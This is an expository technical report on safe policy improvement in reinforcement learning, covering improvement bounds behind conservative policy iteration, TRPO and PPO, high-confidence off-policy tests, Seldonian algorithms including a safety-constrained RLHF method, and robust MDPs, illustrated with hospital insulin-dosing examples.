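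ρ(π_new) − ρ(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × (𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

where 𝔸 is the average advantage of π′'s actions over the states π visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average in any single state. In the example 𝔸 is 0.2 and ε is 0.8, so the bound guarantees a gain only when α is below about 0.036, and the largest gain it guarantees is about 0.008. In fact every α below 0.25 gives a gain, and the best gives 0.0625. The caution comes from having to cover every problem with the same 𝔸 and ε. Kakade and Langford note that one can construct a two-state problem in which the bound is exact.

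### What conservative policy iteration guarantees

For the full algorithm, Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and R, the largest reward per step. If 𝔸 is positive, setting α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The program estimates 𝔸 from samples to within τ/3, where τ is a tolerance. It stops if the estimate is below 2τ/3 and otherwise updates the policy using a cautious version of the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update is an improvement and the program stops within 72R²/τ² rounds, which is 7,200 rounds for R = 1 and τ = 0.1. This limit does not depend on the number of states, but the program needs a subroutine that finds a policy whose 𝔸 is within τ of the best available.

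The improvement may also not be in the return that the designer cares about. Kakade and Langford assume that the program can start in states drawn from a distribution of its choice, and each update improves the average return over those starting states. They want this because a policy may almost never reach the states where it most needs to improve. In their example of a chain of 50 states where two actions lead back and one leads forward, a random policy needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. They conclude that, in general, each update can't also improve the return from the real starting states. In a hospital, the guarantee would cover a mix of patients that the program had chosen, probably in a simulator, and not the patients the hospital admits. If the program uses the real starting distribution, the guarantee does cover those patients, but rare states have little influence on the updates.

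### The trust-region bound

Mixtures are awkward because the program must keep every earlier policy it might draw from. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any new policy, including one computed by a neural network. It replaced the mixing weight with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, moving the probability of a raise from 1/4 to 3/4 gives a distance of 0.5.

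Let α now be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. One can run the two policies side by side on shared random numbers so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The probability that they have reached different states by step t is then at most αt. In any state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αε in size, where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Using the old policy's states in place of the new policy's therefore changes the expected advantage at step t by at most 2 × αt × 2αε = 4α²εt. The discounted sum of t is γ/(1 − γ)², so

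ρ(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

Schulman and colleagues then replace α² with the KL divergence, which is the average, under the old policy, of the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. The square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so

ρ(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The right-hand side equals ρ(π) when π′ = π, so its maximum is at least ρ(π). Because it is a lower bound on ρ(π′), a policy that maximizes it has a return no lower than that of π, provided the advantages are exact.

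For ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. The surrogate gain is at most 2α × 100 = 200α, and the penalty in the total variation form is 39,600α². Even if the surrogate gain reaches its maximum, the bound guarantees an improvement only when α is below about 0.005, and the guaranteed improvement is largest when α is about 0.0025. At that value, a hospital that raises the dose in 25 percent of cases could move to 25.25 percent.

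### TRPO and PPO

Schulman and colleagues say that steps based on C would be very small in practice. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence. The papers call this limit δ, but this report uses η to avoid confusion with the failure probability. TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the largest, and it estimates both the surrogate and the divergence from samples.

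With a fixed limit, improvement is no longer guaranteed. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the best-performing values of the limit η were between 0.04 and 0.13, with γ = 0.99. At that γ, the bound can guarantee a gain only if the largest KL divergence is below about 0.000013, so the steps used in practice are thousands of times too large for the guarantee to hold.

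What remains is a limit on the loss. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) prove bounds that need only the average divergence, which justifies that substitution, and conclude that a TRPO step can lower the return by at most

√(2η) × γε/(1 − γ)²

With η = 0.07, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 3,700. But the performance difference lemma already implies that no policy can lose more than ε/(1 − γ) = 100, so the limit is useful only when η is below about 0.00005.

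Sampling adds an error that the bound leaves out. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, point out that the divergence term comes from a bound on exact quantities, so it does not account for the uncertainty of reweighting the old policy's data. They maximize a lower confidence limit instead, which subtracts from the estimated return

(largest absolute return) × √((1 − δ)d₂ / (δN))

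where N is the number of sampled trajectories and d₂ is the average squared density ratio, equal to 1 if the policies are the same. For returns between −1 and 1, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 0.19 at d₂ = 2 and 0.62 at d₂ = 20.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and others introduced in 2017 as an alternative to TRPO that needs less computation, clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, instead of explicitly limiting divergence. The objective stops rising once an action with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as before, or an action with a negative advantage is 0.8 times as likely. For the hospital that raises the dose in 25 percent of cases, the range is 20 to 30 percent.

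Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the allowed range, but it does not prevent the program from doing so. Engstrom and colleagues observe that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first step is the same as without clipping. The size of that step depends on the slope of the objective and the learning rate. Once a ratio is out of range, the clipped term has no gradient to bring it back.

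### Do the algorithms behave as the theory predicts?

Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control simulated walking robots and measured how much each update changed the policy. TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit, as designed. The PPO versions also kept it low, but their largest probability ratios consistently went outside the clipping range.

Engstrom and colleagues then tested what accounts for PPO's higher scores. The standard PPO program contains nine additions that its paper mentions briefly or not at all, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. They removed these additions from PPO, added them to TRPO, and ran PPO with the additions but without clipping. Each average reward below comes from at least 80 agents.

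| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

The additions generally mattered more than the choice between TRPO and PPO. PPO without clipping did as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. So clipping, the part of PPO that comes from the improvement bound, explains only some of its success.

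*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the estimates that go into each step. Standard programs estimate the gradient, which sets the direction of the update, from about 2,000 state-action pairs. On the Humanoid task, these estimates agreed poorly with a gradient computed from ten million pairs. The agreement got worse as training went on, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The programs calculate advantages using a network that predicts the expected return from each state, and on Walker2d its predictions were wrong by about 50 percent.

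They also compared the surrogate with the true reward along the direction of each update. The two rose together early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, but PPO's steps still consistently pointed toward lower reward on some of the landscapes. The agents still improved over training as a whole, so a rising average score is weak evidence that each step was an improvement.

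*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that when a network approximates the values, its errors can corrupt updates even with infinite data, and that no version of conservative policy iteration for such networks keeps the guarantee for each step. Researchers still use the 2015 bound to design training methods for language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it as a common basis for several of these methods. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the largest KL divergence over all prompts but limits the average over a batch of prompts to make the calculation feasible, as TRPO does with states.

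### Deep SPI

Delgrange and colleagues tried to recover a guarantee for large problems by limiting the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. The ratio must stay between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. They prove that the return never falls and converges to the best possible if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and each update maximizes the expected advantage over all states within this limit.

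The steps can be much larger than Schulman's bound allows because the limit applies to each state separately. Keeping the old probabilities in a state is always permitted and has an expected advantage of zero, so the best permitted change has an expected advantage of at least zero in every state. By the lemma, the return cannot fall. The argument holds only if the advantages are exact and the policy can be chosen separately in each state. With a neural network, the advantages are approximate, and changing the parameters for one state changes the policy in others.

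A further theorem covers a program that learns a compressed model of its environment and improves the policy within it. If no action becomes more than D times as likely, with D below 1/γ, then the real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus

ζ = T × (model error) × (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ))

where T is the average length of an episode under the old policy and the model error combines the average errors in predicted rewards and transitions. The program can measure those errors on the old policy's data, whereas earlier SPI methods need error limits for every state and action.

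At γ = 0.99, however, D must be below 1.0101, so no action's probability can rise by more than about 1 percent, compared with PPO's usual 20 percent. With D = 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps and a model error of 0.001, ζ is about 299. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy has a return above 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, uses a PPO-style clipped objective because a strict limit is much harder to enforce. It puts the model's prediction errors inside the clipped term so that learning the model does not push the policy outside the allowed range. In a small maze designed so that two similar-looking situations need different actions, PPO learned to treat them alike and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI distinguished them and reached about 8.

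Delgrange and colleagues compared the algorithms on 57 Atari games, adding randomness by repeating the previous action with probability 0.3. DeepSPI had higher aggregate scores than PPO and DeepMDP, which trains a similar model without the restriction, and it predicted transitions more accurately than DeepMDP. A variant that trained its policy only on imagined games had a lower median score than either PPO or DeepMDP. These results show that DeepSPI is competitive, but not that each update was an improvement. Engstrom's measurements also give reason to doubt that clipping kept the ratios in range.

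### The moving baseline

All these methods compare a new policy with the previous one, so the baseline moves with every update. A series of real improvements cannot end below its starting point, but these guarantees allow a small loss or a small chance of failure at each step. The losses can add up. With an allowed loss of ζ = 0.02 per step, 100 steps could lose 2. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of steps, so Kakade and Langford divide the allowed failure probability δ among all the rounds their algorithm might need.

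Over many updates, the policy can move arbitrarily far from the original. At a total variation distance of 0.0025 per step, about the size the 2015 bound supports in its best case, 400 steps can produce a policy that shares no actions with the original. If each update can make an action 1.2 times as likely, an action that the original policy chose once in a thousand decisions can become certain after 38 updates.

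The guarantee applies only to the reward that the program measures, because the advantages in the lemma and the bounds are computed from that reward. This limit matters most when the reward is a proxy. Suppose the hospital in the first dosing example measures R1 but cares about R3. It starts with b and moves another randomly chosen 1 percent of its patients to the aggressive rule a2 at each step. Each step raises the average payoff by 0.07 under R1 and lowers it by 0.08 under R3. After 100 steps, all of them improvements under R1, the hospital has gained 7 under R1 and lost 8 under R3.

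Small steps limit the harm from a single update. If the largest absolute advantage under the true reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, a step with a total variation distance of 0.0025 can lower the true return by at most 0.5. But 200 such steps could lower it by 100, the most any policy can lose.

The hospital could check R3 at every step and still make all 100 changes, if it accepted any change that lost at most 0.1 under R3 relative to the previous policy. If it instead compared each policy with the original b, it would reject the second change, because the total loss would be 0.16. Developers of language models often make this kind of comparison when they penalize the KL divergence from a fixed reference model.

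## From 2015: statistical tests a new policy must pass before it replaces the old

A statistical test can check a new policy produced by any method, however much it differs from the old one, whereas the bounds behind conservative policy iteration and TRPO limit how much a policy may change in one step. An analyst runs the test on data collected under the old policy before anyone uses the new one. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a high-confidence lower bound on the return of a policy that has never been run.

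### Importance sampling

Their method starts from importance sampling, which estimates the return of an untried policy by reweighting outcomes recorded under another. For each trajectory (the record of one patient's stay, say), the analyst multiplies the return by a weight:

w = the product over t of π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

This is the density ratio for the whole sequence of decisions. The patient's physiology contributes the same factor to a trajectory's probability under both policies, so it cancels, and the analyst doesn't need to model it.

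Take the earlier glucose example, in which the baseline raises the dose in a quarter of the hours with high glucose and the new policy does so in three quarters. Suppose the staff make two hourly decisions and count a success if glucose is in range afterwards. Sixteen patients treated under the baseline, in the expected proportions, look like this:

| Decisions | Patients | Weight | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
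| Raise in the first hour | 4 | 3 | yes |
| Hold, then raise | 3 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | yes |
| Hold twice | 9 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | no |

The baseline succeeds with 7 of the 16 patients. The weighted average is (4 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 16 = 15/16. This equals the new policy's true success rate, because the policy fails only when it holds twice, which happens with probability 1/16.

The calculation needs the baseline's probability of choosing each recorded action. A computer program can log these probabilities, but clinicians don't record theirs. Reweighting also can't recover trajectories that include actions the baseline never takes. Because Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, the missing trajectories can only lower the estimate on average, so a lower limit remains valid.

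### Why long sequences defeat the simplest bound

An estimate can be too high by chance, so the analyst subtracts a margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that holds for any distribution with a known range. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true return is at least

(average weighted return) − b√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of trajectories and b is the largest value that a weighted return can take.

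If the new policy can be twice as likely as the baseline to take the recorded action at each of 10 steps, the weight can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 10,000 trajectories, returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1,024 × √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 12.5. This is far wider than the range of returns, so the bound is useless. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 630 million trajectories, and each additional step with a ratio of 2 would quadruple that number.

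Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the problem on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must back up one hill to get over another. They used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. They compared four 95 percent lower bounds.

| Method | Lower bound |
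|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which also uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| The paper's new inequality | 0.154 |

The new inequality replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true return. The margin then depends on c instead of b. Raising c widens the margin, but setting it too low discards too much of the return. The analyst chooses c using a twentieth of the trajectories and computes the bound from the others. On mountain car the best threshold was about 100, which reduces the part of the margin that depends on the range to about 0.009.

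The paper's second test used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, built from real data. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement at the 95 percent level, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Unlike a hospital, the site could collect this much data within weeks, because it had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day.

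Weighting each reward only by the decisions made before it can reduce the amount of data needed. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of estimator in a similar marketing simulation. With 100,000 trajectories, he obtained a lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.00432.

### Approximate bounds

Tests that need even less data rely on assumptions that are not exactly true. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. Bootstrapping draws, say, 2,000 new samples from the recorded trajectories, with replacement, and computes the average weighted return of each. It then sorts these averages and takes the lower limit from near the bottom, with a correction for skew.

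*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the second paper that year by the same three researchers, tested these methods on synthetic data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. Each method was allowed to be wrong 5 percent of the time. The strict inequality was never wrong in 100,000 trials, which means its guarantee makes it much more cautious than the user asked for. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5 percent as they grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 percent throughout. In a larger run in Thomas's dissertation, the bootstrap was wrong slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

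Another approach is to learn a model of the environment from the records and simulate the new policy in it. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) did this for each bootstrap sample of the records and got tighter bounds with less data than importance sampling needed. But the model can be wrong, and more data won't fix it if its form can't represent the environment. In one test, a badly chosen model gave bounds that were much too low. An error in the other direction would have passed bad policies. Hanna and colleagues also tested a method that uses the model only to reduce the variance of the importance-sampling estimate, so the model's errors matter less as data accumulate. They recommend this method when the model's quality is unknown. If the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, as with many clinical records, they say the purely model-based method may be the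 only option.

### The test as an algorithm

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* turns the lower bound into a procedure for changing a policy:

1. The user chooses δ and a return, ρ₋, that the new policy must reach. In the experiments, ρ₋ was the estimated return of the initial policy.
2. The program puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Using only the training set, it looks for policies that it predicts will pass the test and picks the one with the highest estimated return. If it finds none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted lower bound.
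4. It computes a lower bound for this one candidate from the test set, at confidence 1 − δ.
5. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

The split is necessary because a search over many policies can find one that passes the test by luck. If a program tested two bad policies on the same data, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 2δ. Testing a thousand bad policies at δ = 0.05 would produce about 50 false passes on average, and the program would return the policy that looked best.

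With few trajectories, the program tends to find a candidate that does very well on the training set but fails the test. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues consider only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, as in conservative policy iteration, and choose the proportion by cross-validation. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the two policies have equal weight, the mixture takes that action with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This restriction makes the candidate more likely to pass, but the guarantee comes entirely from the test.

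The guarantee is frequentist, so a policy that passes does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being better than the baseline. If 100 hospitals each test a candidate that is slightly worse than its baseline, up to 5 of them may adopt it, and all of those adoptions would be mistakes.

The test compares the candidate with a fixed number, ρ₋, which is itself an estimate. If the hospital underestimates its present return by 0.02, a policy that is 0.01 worse than present practice can legitimately pass. Testing the difference between the two policies' returns avoids this.

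### Experiments and the erratum

On mountain car, the program with the strict inequality did not change the policy with 50 trajectories. It made safe improvements with 900, or with 400 when it also used cross-validation. With 5,000, all versions found an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues also developed Daedalus, an algorithm that runs the procedure repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect the next batch of data. With the bootstrap, it could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. After 200 trajectories on mountain car, the t-test and bootstrap versions of Daedalus had normalized returns of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single run on the same amount of data, because better policies produce more useful data. On a grid of 16 squares, conservative policy iteration would have needed more than the experiment's roughly 1,400 trajectories to justify even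 one change.

The programs accepted no bad policies on the grid or in a marketing simulation, and their error rate on mountain car was below 0.6 percent, against the 5 percent allowed. The marketing result is weak evidence because the curves average only 10 trials, and a method that failed in 5 percent of trials would have about a 60 percent chance of no failures in 10.

Daedalus compares every candidate with the same ρ₋, the initial policy's estimated return, so small losses can't accumulate as they can when each policy only has to match the previous one. However, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy can grow with the number of rounds. The 2015 paper bounded this probability over k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. With δ = 0.05, the bound after 10 rounds is 0.5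 instead of 0.1, and after 20 rounds it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

The corrected limit adds up the chances of error in each round, and it may be too pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one error in 10 rounds would be at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody had shown whether this lower limit holds.

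A user who plans 10 rounds can set δ to 0.005 in each to keep the total at 0.05. Under Hoeffding's inequality this widens the margin by about a third, or requires about 77 percent more data for the same margin. The user has to fix the number of rounds in advance or assign each new round a smaller share of what remains.

The version of Daedalus in the experiments also reused old test data in later rounds. Those data had already influenced which policies the program ran, and therefore which candidate it proposed next, so the strict guarantee for this version holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues judged the resulting bias small compared with the advantage of a test set that grows each round, and the low error rates are consistent with that.

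### Letting the user define the unwanted behavior

The tested quantity doesn't have to be the reward that the program maximizes. For example, a hospital might want a dosing rule that lowers average glucose, but also want to be confident that the rule doesn't cause more episodes of low glucose. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls algorithms that allow this "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction who has to work with probabilities in a world where fixed laws of robotics have failed.

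The later version, published in *Science* in 2019 by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, defines such an algorithm by the condition

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, alg(D) is what the algorithm returns, and g is a measure of unwanted behavior that is positive when there is too much of it. The user supplies g and δ and may add further conditions, each with its own δ. For policies, g is the difference in the unwanted outcome between the new policy and the initial one, so the condition is again relative to a baseline. The user has to recognize a bad outcome in the records but doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

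The *Science* paper applied this to a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and g measured the increase in low blood sugar. A standard algorithm, which picked the policy with the best estimated return, often proposed policies that caused more low blood sugar, even though its reward penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policy in any of 200 trials, and it could improve the policy with one to five months of data.

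In a second application, three standard methods predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. They overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions had about a 95 percent probability of keeping the expected gap within the researchers' chosen limit of 0.05.

In the first dosing example, a hospital that tested only R1 would adopt the aggressive rule a2. If it also tested for losses under R3, it would reject a2 but could still adopt the cautious revision a1. If it tested for losses under each of R1 to R4, it would reject a1 as well. This would come close to Bewley's unanimity rule, but with some chance of error.

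UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page that explains the framework, says that demanding certainty would leave an algorithm "paralyzed with indecision", which is why the user accepts a nonzero δ. This lets the algorithm act on limited data, but it doesn't help when the user's conditions conflict. Some common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and a user who asks for all of them will get "No Solution Found" however much data there is. The framework also doesn't address bad behavior that the user never thought of, so if the hospital never writes down R3, no test will reject a2.

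### Changing only part of a policy

A pass-or-fail test can reject a policy that is much better for some patients because the evidence about the others is weak. For choices between two treatments, *Policy Learning with Abstention* addresses this problem by letting the new policy abstain for some patients, who are then treated according to the baseline. The method uses half of the training data to find a set of policies whose estimated results are all close to the best. For each of these policies, it creates a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the data to choose the version with the highest score, counting each abstention as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus.

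*Policy Learning with Abstention* runs this with five bonus sizes and tests each resulting policy against the baseline on separate data. Because there can be up to five tests, each uses δ/5, or 0.01 for an overall δ of 0.05. The program returns the first policy whose lower bound on its improvement over the baseline is above zero.

Abstaining helps because patients who get the baseline treatment add neither gain nor noise to the estimated difference. Suppose a new rule improves results by 0.05 for half of the patients and makes no difference for the rest. Changing the treatment for everyone or only for the half that benefits gives the same average gain of 0.025, but changing it only for that half removes about half of the variance, so the test needs about half as many patients.

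With 1,000 or more simulated patients, the method improved on the baseline more often than two versions of the 2015 test, and by more on average, while keeping its mistake rate within the allowed 0.05. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method that tested only the policy with the best estimated result did better. The experiments used known treatment probabilities and a single decision per patient. The method would need to be extended to choose an insulin dose from a continuous range.

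*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) continuously adjusts how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. It limits the density ratio between an optimized policy and the safe policy by a threshold. A threshold near zero reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one allows the optimized policy in full. Starting near zero, the method raises the threshold as long as the reweighted losses in the safe policy's records, plus a correction for sampling error, stay within the user's tolerance α.

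Limiting the ratio for a whole response also limits the importance weights. In the 10-step example, if the weight for the whole sequence could reach only 2 instead of 1,024, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.024 instead of 12.5. But the new policy can't depart as far from the old one. The method guarantees that the expected loss, averaged over the datasets the user might have collected, is at most α, whereas a Seldonian test limits the probability that the loss is too high. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the program wasted fewer trials on infeasible molecules.

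### Safety tests for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses, and the language model then learns to score well on it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added a Seldonian test to this process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. The language model learns to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold τ. The method then uses separate prompts and a t-test to compute an upper limit on the average cost. If that limit is above τ, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the original model.

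This test avoids enormous weights because a developer can run a new language model on test prompts without exposing anyone to the responses, and so doesn't need to reweight the old model's outputs. A hospital can't try a dosing rule without exposing patients to it.

With τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and a small model, Chittepu and colleagues found no unsafe results in 30 trials. This supports the guarantee, because if the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials would all be safe only about 4 percent of the time. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well it rejects unsafe ones. In a second experiment with a larger model, they compared the method with Safe RLHF, which has the same two scores but no test, at five thresholds from 0 to −12. The new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, but they ran only one trial at each threshold.

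The new method's extra caution did not make the model less useful in a small test. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged the new method's response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged that response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

The condition limits average cost, so a model can meet it and still cause rare, serious harm. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a threshold of 0. The test also relies on the cost model's scores. If that model misses some kind of harm, testing on more prompts will only make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

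### What a pass certifies

Each of these tests gives a guarantee only about the recorded outcome, and only for the population that produced the data. A hospital that tests a dosing rule on glucose readings learns nothing directly about survival. Even for glucose, the reweighting is valid only if the records include everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the results. If clinicians raised the dose mainly for patients who looked strong, and never recorded that judgment, raising the dose will look better than it is.

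The population can also change. Suppose a new rule raises the success rate from 0.60 to 0.70 for patients without kidney disease and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30 for those with the disease. If 10 percent of the patients in the records have kidney disease, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.07, and with enough records the rule will pass the test. On a ward where 40 percent have kidney disease, the same rule lowers the success rate by 0.02. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for language models, whose users may learn to rephrase harmful requests. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because conditions change.

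Even in the original population, the rule harms one patient in ten on average, and a test of the overall mean will not detect this. A Seldonian condition for patients with kidney disease would detect it, if the hospital thought to include one. That condition would be tested on only a tenth of the records, so its margin would be about three times as wide, and many rules that are safe for those patients would fail it.

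## 2016: taking the worst case of the difference from the baseline

A hospital that tests a finished dosing rule must accept or reject the whole rule, even if it has many records for most patients but few for those with kidney disease. Petrik and colleagues raised this objection to the 2015 tests. They proposed building a model of the patients from the records, keeping track of where the model may be wrong, and changing the baseline only where the model is accurate enough to guarantee a gain. Their objective is the worst-case difference from the baseline, which also led to choosing the cautious revision a1 in the first dosing example.

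### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP replaces the single model of the transition probabilities in an MDP with a set of plausible models, and scores a policy by its return under the worst of them. Researchers describe this as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an opponent, called nature, then picks the model that gives that policy the lowest return.

In the 2016 paper, nature may choose, for each state s and action a, any probabilities whose absolute differences from the estimated ones add up to at most e(s, a). If the records contain N(s, a) observations of that pair, the paper sets

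e(s, a) = √( 2/N(s, a) × ln(|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities then lie within these limits for every pair at once.

In the earlier glucose example there are two states (high and in range) and two actions (hold and raise). Suppose that a raise no longer always works, and that 65 percent of the 24 recorded raises at high glucose brought it into range. With δ = 0.05, e is about 0.7. Moving 0.35 of probability from one outcome to the other changes both probabilities by 0.35, for a total of 0.7, so nature can set the chance that a raise works anywhere from 0.3 to 1. After 1,000 raises, e would be about 0.11. Larger problems need far more data. On the 25-square grid that Laroche and colleagues used, a state-action pair with 12 or fewer observations has an e above 2. Two sets of probabilities can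 differ by at most 2, so nature can choose any probabilities for that pair.

The worst-case probabilities are chosen separately for each state-action pair, a property called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that this property makes ordinary robust MDPs tractable. A program can find the worst probabilities one state at a time and compute the best policy with variants of the algorithms for standard MDPs.

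### One model for both policies

In their objective, Petrik and colleagues calculate both returns, ρ(π, ξ) and ρ(π_B, ξ), under the same model ξ from the set Ξ that nature can choose from. The usual approach, as they describe it, is to adopt π only if

min over ξ of ρ(π, ξ) ≥ max over ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ)

so that one model can determine the left side and a different model the right.

In the glucose example, the baseline raises the dose in a quarter of the hours with high glucose, the new policy raises it in three quarters of them, and each hour in range earns 1.

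| Chance that a raise works | Baseline's return | New policy's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 2.37 | 1.21 |
| 0.65 | 1.97 | 3.31 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The new policy gains at least 1.21 over the baseline whatever the true chance is. The separate comparison rejects it because its worst return, 2.37, is below the baseline's best, 2.50. But no hospital could see both returns, because the new policy's worst requires that raises rarely work and the baseline's best requires that they always do. In the first dosing example, the separate comparison rejects a1, and it would even reject b as a replacement for itself, because b's worst return is −2 and its best is 5.

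Petrik and colleagues give an example in which a policy makes two decisions. In the first, the baseline's action is known to earn 0 and an alternative is known to earn 1. Both actions lead to a second state, where both policies take the same action and receive +10 under one model or −10 under another. The separate comparison keeps the baseline because the alternative's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, even though the alternative earns 1 more under either model. With these numbers, the comparison would reject any first-step gain below 20, and replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the missed gain arbitrarily large.

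### What the solution guarantees

Keeping the baseline is always an option, so the solution is never worse than the baseline if the true model is in Ξ. By the construction of e, the true model is in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the SPI guarantee with no allowed shortfall.

The best policy may have to randomize. In the paper's example, one change to the baseline gains 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, and another change does the reverse, so neither guarantees a gain. A policy that picks between them with a fair coin gains 1/2 on average under both models. The best deterministic policy guarantees a gain of 0 here, so deterministic policies cannot always achieve even a fixed fraction of the gain that randomized policies can guarantee. Grand-Clément points out that in healthcare it may be hard to explain to practitioners why part of a treatment decision should be random.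 A hospital that refuses to randomize may have to keep a baseline that it could have improved.

The paper also limits how far the solution π_S can fall short of the best possible policy π* in the true MDP:

ρ(π*) − ρ(π_S) ≤ 2γR/(1 − γ)² × (e* + e_B)

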